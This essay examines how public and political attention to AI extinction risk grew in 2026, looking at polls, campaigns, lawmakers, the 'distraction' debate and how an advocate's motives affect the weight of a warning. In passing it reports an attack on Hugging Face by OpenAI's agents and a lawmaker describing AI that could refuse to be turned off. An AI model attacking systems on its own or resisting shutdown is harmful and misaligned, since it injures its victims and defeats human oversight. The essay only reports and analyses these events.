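Polls commissioned by advocacy groups often measure agreement with even weaker claims. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, worked with the progressive pollster Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that 60 to 65 per cent in each state agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity".

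The statement is only that AI "could" "eventually" pose "a risk". Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in the next two centuries should agree with it, and so should Coxon, who thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control. Both would be counted in the same 60 per cent, so the poll does not measure how worried people are. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads out, whatever the subject. Asking for the chance of extinction by a particular year would avoid both problems, though many people find probabilities difficult.

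Questions about remedies can be similarly one-sided. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reported that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would object to an off switch if the question didn't mention its possible drawbacks.

The industry's defenders have pointed out that polls can be campaign material. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, attacks a March 2026 report by Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research. It notes that the report's last slide identifies which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to be careful with the report's tests of political messages, but a weaker objection to its ranking of issues, since a firm that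 advises candidates needs to know what voters care about.

### Where AI ranks

In that March report, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* described AI as a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions are accurate, because those three issues ranked even lower than AI.

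By September AI had climbed seven places to 22nd, about level with crime. Shor wrote that its salience had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. The climb exaggerates the change if many issues in the middle of the list have similar scores, since a small rise could then move AI past several of them. A poll taken during a week of dramatic news may also catch a temporary peak. Even Zvi, who was delighted by the polls, doubted that the hostility to AI would look as strong after an adjustment for how little most people think about it.

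Other measures from before the summer were lower still. In a poll for the American magazine The Argument, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as important. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff published that spring, found that 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living.

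None of these rankings lists extinction as a separate issue. A voter who calls AI important may be thinking of jobs, children's use of chatbots or electricity bills. Emerson College Polling found, for instance, that opposition to data centres rose by 27 points among voters with postgraduate degrees between December 2025 and July 2026. Campaigners for stricter rules may benefit from this opposition, but it is not evidence that they persuaded anyone about the risks of superintelligence.

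### Events or campaigns?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden incident, typically something like an oil spill, that draws attention to an issue. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition well. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was not an accident, but it had a similar effect because millions of people could suddenly try the technology themselves.

The number of Swedish opinion pieces about AI began rising sharply in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but two months before FLI published its letter calling for a pause. Without ChatGPT, few newspaper readers would have understood what FLI wanted to pause. But using a chatbot to write an essay does not naturally make people think of extinction, and in Sweden articles about short-term risks increased much more than those about long-term ones. ChatGPT probably explains most of the new attention to AI, while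 advocates probably explain more of the attention to extinction, but nobody has properly tested either claim.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 18 other members of Congress asked for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders then proposed a ban on superintelligence, about a week before Common Dreams published *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) on 6 September. Coxon resigned on 8 September, so his resignation cannot have caused either the request or the proposal. The attack came before both, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it caused them.

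The public may have reacted to different things. By Shor's figures, AI's importance to voters rose at least as much in one week in September as in the year he compared it with, which included the attack on Hugging Face. That seems to have been the week when Coxon's warning spread, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and Donald Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. This suggests that ordinary voters responded more to a public argument between famous people than to a technical incident.

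But the attack may have made the argument possible by giving Coxon's audience a recent example, which earlier resigners had lacked. Advocates had prepared some of the people who explained the attack, and campaigners also used it directly. In August the research firm Engagious tested a script that moved from present problems, through the attack, to AI as a future threat to humanity (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). A viewer persuaded by such a script would have been influenced by both the attack and the campaign.

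More capable AI could also have caused both the campaigns and the public concern. It makes serious incidents more likely, researchers more frightened and donors more generous. The two would then rise together even if the campaigns had no effect.

A better test would compare people who experienced the same event but saw different amounts of campaigning. Suppose FLI had advertised in a randomly chosen half of America's television markets, and a pollster had asked people in every market whether AI was among their top issues. The table gives invented results.

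| Share naming AI as a top issue | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Markets without advertisements | 4% | 8% |
| Markets with advertisements | 5% | 12% |

Here the advertisements alone add one point, the attack alone adds four, and the two together add eight. The extra three points come from the combination, perhaps because viewers who had seen the advertisements understood the attack differently. The markets have to be chosen at random because FLI might otherwise advertise where people are already worried. ControlAI could run a similar test on politicians by choosing at random which ones to approach first, then comparing what the two groups said about AI in the following months.

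The closest existing test is the survey experiment by Battiston and colleagues. They presented competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation, then measured support for various policies and whether people signed real petitions on Change.org. The arguments shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions. However, Battiston and colleagues report that the arguments also made people less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. The arguments were about economics, not extinction, and people encountered them in a survey rather than over months of news. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a campaign that changes opinions will also put pressure on governments.

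### Meetings with lawmakers

Casar is the clearest case of a legislator whom advocates may have influenced directly. According to Zvi, Casar became convinced of existential risk by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Consistent with this, he described superintelligence in an NPR interview as an "AI superweapon" that could become smarter than humans and refuse to be turned off (WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, 2026).

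Zvi takes the case as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work, though he is an advocate himself and has reason to hope so. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and has campaigned against the AI industry's political spending, so he might have wanted to regulate the industry anyway. In his August letter he complained about threats to millions of workers' jobs as well as to safety. The book may explain why he wants a ban on superintelligence in particular, rather than why he opposes the AI companies.

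The members of Congress who read the book are not a random sample, either. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing and recommended it, but he had been giving speeches since 2007 about AI surpassing humans and used the book to support a view he already held.

The events of summer 2026 made it easier for advocates to meet legislators. Nate Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares is describing his own influence and may overstate it, but his account fits the general pattern of interest. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), an article for an association of privacy professionals, links the new proposals in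 Congress to fears of losing control after the summer's cyber incidents.

A Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn illustrates how advocates can build on events. Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, displayed a slide about the Hugging Face attack. Three of the five witnesses came from organisations concerned with dangerous AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The attack gave senators a reason to hold the hearing, and people from the AI safety field explained what it meant. An enthusiastic observer quoted by Zvi reported that one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves, and that the senators discussed loss of control and loss of life, though not necessarily extinction.

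Lawmakers hear from sceptics as well as advocates. At an earlier private meeting about AI, described on the website of Rep. Min's office, a member of Congress asked whether humanity might be "engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI safety, attended, as did ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, who replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Congress's interest has also faded before. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* welcomed a wave of concern among politicians but acknowledged an earlier one in spring 2023. When the article was published, Congress seemed ready to consider a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

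### Speeches and laws

On 15 September FLI brought many of these politicians together at a Washington hotel for its Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers. FLI presumably began organising an event of this size before Coxon resigned a week earlier, so it was well placed to benefit from the publicity.

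The speakers agreed on much less than their joint appearance suggested. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, while Representative Lori Trahan promoted a modest bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Leading the Future, the industry-funded group that opposes state AI laws, had praised the pair for their bipartisanship. Obernolte had met OpenAI's head of global affairs the day before. The article expressed doubt that the enthusiasm would easily lead to concrete action.

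Candidates who mention AI often raise other issues alongside it. A study of the 2026 campaigns, reported by Gizmodo, found that 76 per cent of Republican candidates concerned with AI raised China or national security, compared with 24 per cent of Democrats. The policy researcher Anton Leicht expects this to continue, writing in *Seductive Salience* that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". He therefore disagrees with advocates who count it as a victory when a senator like Sanders talks about AI safety. Once an issue matters to voters, politicians fit it into disputes they already have, and the experts who first raised it lose control of what happens next.

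Polls help bring public concern into politicians' speeches. When NPR asked Casar whether his bill had support, he cited a Data for Progress survey in which about 70 per cent of Americans favoured an immediate ban on superintelligence. When the interviewer then asked about support from his colleagues, he gave no number.

His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that humans cannot control and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reported in mid-September that the formal text was still to come. Trump had rejected further regulation two days earlier, and Representative Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, objected that China would not accept the same limits. By early October, Congress had passed no law restricting the development of superintelligence.

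The states have done more, and they acted before most voters were paying attention. California's reporting requirements for large AI developers took effect in January 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face and while AI ranked near the bottom of Blue Rose's list, so neither the summer's events nor a surge in public concern can explain that law. Advocates who work quietly with a few interested legislators may get more from them than a famous campaign does, at least while the industry is not fighting hard. Alex Bores, who championed AI regulation in the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost after Leading the Future spent millions of dollars to defeat him.

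## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the fullest early statement of the distraction charge within days of FLI's pause letter in March 2023. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They said companies were taking other people's work to train their models and exploiting workers, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted the blame from the people who build AI to the AI itself.

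Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the same letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* claimed that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from urgent problems. Where FLI had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. Pausing new models would help neither group. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, but saw little political will even to consider it.

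In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A company may give up nothing today by promising to prevent a future catastrophe, but a law on copyright, discrimination or wages could cost it money immediately.

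The charge could be true even if advocates are honest and the risk of extinction is real. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but thought most signatories of the 22-word statement expected this to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate. If so, they argued, existing harms should come first, and extreme risks should be discussed without dominating the conversation. Their argument is weaker if the advance is close, as the signatories of Pacing the Frontier feared in 2026.

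*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the charge into three questions: whether a supposed effect of extinction talk has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether the effect takes attention from present harms. Investment in AI did rise, for example, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. The paper adds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms because these can damage their brands. More talk about extinction may reduce only some kinds of attention to other harms.

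### Public concern

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

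Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening passages, which were about existential threats for one group, immediate harms for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read none. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the groups' responses.

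Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause, or be able to cause, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats.

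| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few would probably look significant by chance. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable of causing it.

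The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After the correction, its P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment found a slight rise, and its reported P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. But half the participants in May were British and none in June were, so the June experiment could have missed an effect that exists only in Britain.

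Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They expected both to have about the same impact if they occurred, which is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity. Extinction ranked last in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, who also conclude that campaigns built around it have not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, such campaigns can't have drawn many people away from other causes.

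The charge looks wrong about public concern, at least in the short term. But the experiments measured what people said after reading five short texts, and the main results come from ratings that let participants express concern about one risk without lowering their rating of another. Editors, funders and committees have limited resources and must choose between risks. An editor who sends her only AI reporter to a hearing on rogue AI has nobody to investigate a hospital's diagnostic software that day. Funders with little money left and committees with little time face similar choices repeatedly over many years.

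In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, a more careful claim than the one in her paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise interprets the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals. It considers the question still open for institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

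### News space and online interest

Extinction gets too little news coverage to have displaced much else. Allaham and colleagues found it in only about 7 per cent of articles that reported any harm from AI. It may still have displaced other stories from the front page on particular days, such as when the 22-word statement came out, but nobody has established what editors would have printed instead.

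Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for signs of distraction outside newspapers, examining new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He published it on the Effective Altruism Forum that December, after noticing that people on both sides asserted their view without checking it. He works in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety camp than to its critics, and most of the forum's readers probably hoped for his conclusion.

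He used the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten showed no clear effect. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose with interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1, both small effects. The fall for copyright means little, because most people who look it up are not thinking about AI. The fall for "AI ethics" is more relevant, although total searches for it were higher after the alarm of spring 2023 than before.

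Grunewald called this weak evidence because the method works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and a new model or a government announcement could easily have done so.

Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, all suddenly gained Twitter followers around the time extinction was in the news. This is evidence against the idea that the subject drowned them out. But some of the new followers may have wanted their views on extinction rather than on wage theft or surveillance. Follower counts also don't measure how much other work a critic gives up by spending a week rebutting an open letter.

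Environmentalism is a poor guide to whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms. People rarely accuse those who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing or lost habitats, and some advocates conclude that the complaint about AI is equally unnecessary. Grunewald was less sure, because few environmentalists care about present damage but reject the more speculative dangers, so they have less to disagree about. He also thought that climate change might have distracted from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But Santosh Harish, a researcher he cited, did not think it had, because rich countries took up climate change after they had begun to control air pollution.

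### Philanthropic money

Groups that work on present harms did not lose their main funders when the risk of extinction gained public attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, after the two open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, but gave no timetable.

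Grunewald's figures come from only two foundations, Ford and MacArthur, and cover three recipients. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities in the spring might not have affected grants by August. Later announcements are consistent with these figures, however. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and culture.

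This is much less than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI and biosecurity in 2026 alone. A large gap can leave ethics groups outnumbered in Washington, and better-paid fellowships may attract young researchers who would otherwise have studied discrimination. But the gap is not evidence that one side took the other's money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given mostly to global health, so if work on extinction displaced anything in their budget, it was more likely to be health programmes such as malaria nets than work on algorithmic bias.

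On the limited evidence available, the charge therefore fails for the established foundations, but it could still prove right about new donors. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who are about to give away fortunes for the first time have no settled giving habits, and many of them will hear about extinction before they hear about groups like DAIR that work on present harms.

### Legislative time

Legislative time is the most plausible thing for attention to extinction to take away from present harms, because a session has a fixed number of days. The risk of extinction also reached senior politicians quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public judges risks, notes that by November 2023 the subject had come up at the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament.

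Two events from that autumn offer conflicting evidence. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence for the charge. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive".

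When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had abandoned it more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument had held up for public policy either, because the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were reluctant to work together.

American state legislatures provide a larger sample. In *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted by main subject 210 bills that could affect private companies. AI safety accounted for 5.4 per cent of the bills and frontier models for 2.9 per cent. Automated decisions in high-risk areas accounted for 11.7 per cent, employment for 9.6 per cent and health for 8.8 per cent.

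The laws that passed dealt even less with catastrophe. MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, used a wider definition in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and counted 144 new AI laws in 2025. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes. Two, in California and New York, required safety reports from frontier developers, and MultiState called them "headline-grabbing". Headlines alone would have given a very misleading picture of what legislators did that year.

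The pattern continued in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen covered companion chatbots or similar products, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a new frontier safety law. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes legislators turning from broad bills to narrow ones on a growing range of specific harms.

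Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including in Colorado, which greatly scaled back its pioneering 2024 law. This looks like what Gebru and Bender feared, but if attention had shifted from discrimination to extinction, we would expect more states to have passed laws on frontier models, and few did. Gluck and colleagues point to opposition from industry and free-market groups, who warned that broad laws would stifle innovation. Brennen thinks federal pressure also shaped what the states did. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, but said the federal government should leave laws on child safety and data centres alone. Many states then legislated on those subjects.

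Connecticut comes closest to a direct swap. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, legislators there gave up on a comprehensive law after two failed attempts and passed a narrower one covering frontier developers, chatbots and young people's safety. However, the comprehensive version had already failed by then, and Brennen found that the new law's frontier-developer provisions only protect whistleblowers. New York's example suggests that one legislature can handle both subjects. After passing its frontier safety law in 2025, the legislature considered a bill against algorithmic discrimination, with independent audits of high-risk systems, which the state Senate approved in 2026.

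These counts mostly cover the states, and they end before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Congress has less time for AI than the fifty state legislatures combined, and that autumn it spent some of that time on rogue AI and a proposed ban on superintelligence. Members may have postponed work on hiring software or copyright to make room, or they may have had no such work planned. Comparing the subjects of committee hearings before and after September would help show which happened.

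## Does a publicity motive count against a warning?

If a critic proved that an advocate had warned of extinction only to become famous, people would rightly think less of the advocate, but AI would be just as dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. One common form is the circumstantial ad hominem, which Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* describes as an attack on a source's bias. The critic treats someone's job, wealth or relationships as a refutation, as in "She takes Dustin Moskovitz's money, so her forecast is wrong" or "He sells AI chips, so he must be wrong that AI is safe".

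Advocates use this point in their own defence. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that a chief executive's reasons for discussing danger may affect how far we trust him, but not how a machine cleverer than people would behave. It concludes that readers should examine the arguments about AI.

That is good advice for people who can assess the technical arguments, but most can't, and the page doesn't rely on those arguments alone. It mentions that a Nobel laureate and the most-cited living scientist are worried, and that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15 per cent in 2023. Khan's expertise is in competition law. A reader who is impressed by these names is relying on testimony, and the motives of people who testify matter.

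### When motives matter

The philosopher Douglas Walton defended some arguments from bias. According to Scientific American, he proposes in his book *Media Argumentation* that fallacies such as the ad hominem are corruptions of good arguments. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial ad hominem as defeasible, meaning it can be reasonable until someone gives a good reason to drop it. Each type of argument comes with critical questions for testing it.

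When an advocate is paid, it is sensible to ask whether the payment is real, whether it rewards one conclusion over another, and whether the audience can check the claim without trusting the speaker. A mathematician's pay is irrelevant to her published proof because other mathematicians can check every line, but a jury may have only a paid witness's word that he saw the defendant at the scene. Warnings about AI include both kinds of claim. Outsiders can repeat a test of whether a model finds software bugs, but few people can judge whether a future machine would resist human control.

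In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A novice who can't judge the arguments directly may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. But Goldman warned that a polished debater can seem better informed than she is. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a similar list of questions to policymakers.

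Goldman argues that a novice with no other reason to prefer either of two experts should trust an unbiased one over one with a clear bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were dishonest, since companies may sponsor trials of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knows about the gap should be less impressed when a company's study avoids an unfavourable conclusion. Goldman also worried that a whole field might exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which an outsider would struggle to detect because the other experts would share the bias. The self-promotion charge against AI safety is a version of this worry.

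He thought track records might be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Nobody can have a record of correct predictions of human extinction, so a novice has to judge experts by their forecasts about smaller matters, such as how soon a model will be able to do a particular task. Success at those is only indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction.

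*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* does not accept this approach. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but proposes giving up the problem as Goldman posed it. A legislator voting on an AI bill still needs some way to decide whom to believe.

### How much a warning is worth

Goldman's rule about bias doesn't quantify how much less to trust a biased expert. Elsewhere in the paper he uses the likelihood ratio, which also works for motives. This ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

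In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 100 carry a serious risk, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 10 per cent before anyone gives a warning. The table compares three invented people who might warn about these technologies.

| Who warns | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
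| Alarmist, who warns whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never silent |
| Publicity seeker, who gains by warning | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Reluctant witness, who loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

The alarmist warns about everything, so his warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and a listener should ignore them. The publicity seeker warns about 90 of the dangerous technologies and 720 of the safe ones, so only 11 per cent of her warnings are right. The reluctant witness says nothing about most real dangers, but he rarely raises a false alarm. He warns about 30 dangerous technologies and 27 safe ones, so 53 per cent of his warnings are right.

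None of these warnings lowers the chance of danger below 10 per cent. A publicity motive can make a warning almost worthless, but it is not evidence of safety. A listener who took the speaker for a reluctant witness would put the chance of danger at 53 per cent, then lower it to 11 per cent on learning that she was a publicity seeker. That drop feels like good news about the technology, but it only returns the listener to roughly where he began.

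A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger. This could happen if a company hid real defects for fear of lawsuits but boasted about imaginary powers to impress investors. If it warned about 20 per cent of dangerous technologies and 40 per cent of safe ones, a warning would reduce the chance of danger to about 5 per cent. The strongest form of the marketing charge implies that AI companies behave in a similar way. To establish it, a critic would need to show both that the companies enjoy publicity and that they keep quiet about real dangers.

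The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 1 per cent would reach only 9 per cent after hearing the reluctant witness. Two reasonable people could therefore agree about an advocate's motives and still disagree about the risk from AI.

### Warnings that cost something

People who give something up to issue a warning, as Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares, have some of the credibility of a reluctant witness. Their sacrifice makes it less likely that they are lying. But they can still be mistaken, like the followers of the American preacher William Miller who left their crops unharvested in 1844 because they expected Christ to return that October.

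A sincere warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker's judgement is reliable. Suppose AI researchers always say what they think, but friends, reading and temperament also affect what they believe. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of coming to believe in the danger if it is real, and a 25 per cent chance if it isn't. A warning from one of them then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a 10 per cent probability of danger to 18 per cent. The reluctant witness's warning would raise it to 53 per cent because he is hard to fool as well as honest.

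Outsiders also struggle to judge how much someone sacrifices by giving a warning, since a researcher who gives up a salary may gain standing. The best evidence would come from people who lost both income and standing by speaking out, though the public is less likely to hear about them.

### Agreement within a network

Ten warnings would be much stronger evidence than one if the people giving them had reached their conclusions separately. One reluctant witness would raise the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 92 per cent. If the second repeated whatever the first said, the chance would stay at 53 per cent.

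Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. The same is true if the followers sometimes disagree with the guru, as long as they are just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman therefore argued that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group that takes its opinions from a few leaders.

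Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a careful scientist who compares several gurus before deciding to follow one. Her choice may be evidence that he is reliable, but that depends on how she chose, which a count of names doesn't show.

Most real cases fall between full independence and blind repetition. Suppose that, once the first reluctant witness has warned, a colleague joins him 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 60 per cent if it isn't. The colleague's support raises the chance that the danger is real from 53 per cent to 63 per cent, which is useful but far less than the 92 per cent that a fully independent second warning would give.

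Goldman says a second opinion can add support if the second person has separate evidence, or has listened to the first person's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none. Katja Grace, who argued at length with people who worried about AI before joining them, is closer to the second case. But some of the agreement within the movement may exist only because sceptics have left.

A shared donor is one reason to suspect that two people's warnings aren't independent, and a long acquaintance is another. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio didn't need Moskovitz's money to become famous, but they have known each other for decades. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who rejects their conclusion, so counting only the two who agree would overstate the case.

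### One resignation among thousands

Selection creates a different problem. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of resigning dramatically in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so at least one dramatic resignation is about 99 per cent likely.

Suppose that a real danger would triple each researcher's chance of resigning to 0.3 per cent. At least one resignation would be almost certain with or without the danger, so a single case is almost no evidence of it. The total is more useful, because we would expect about five resignations without the danger and 15 with it. A resignation from a team of 50 chosen in advance would also be more informative, since the chance of at least one would be about 5 per cent without the danger and 14 per cent with it.

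Resignations aren't independent, because colleagues talk and one departure may encourage another. News coverage is also selective. A researcher who leaves because he thinks the danger is exaggerated has a much less exciting story, and he may not bother to announce it.

An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid most of these problems, provided it asked for a probability over a stated period and reported how many people didn't answer. The Pacing the Frontier letter can't replace such a survey, because people decided for themselves whether to sign. Even a good survey would measure only what staff believe. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to work for these companies, while others may join because they are worried and want to help.

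### People who profit from reassurance

The same rules apply to people who gain when the public feels safe. Jensen Huang's company sells most of its chips to firms racing to build more capable AI, so he would probably say that the danger is exaggerated whether or not it is. If an executive reassures the public about 95 per cent of safe technologies and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, his reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the danger only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. His motive makes his opinion almost useless as evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think AI is more dangerous.

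Several think tanks with the same industry donors shouldn't count as several independent opinions. With thousands of AI researchers to choose from, a reporter can always find one who will call the risk of extinction nonsense.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. A serious warning from Huang would be an example, as would an announcement by MIRI that it had overestimated the danger. Narayanan made such a statement when he admitted that he had been wrong about distraction, giving up an argument that helped his own side.

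### The nuclear winter campaign of 1983

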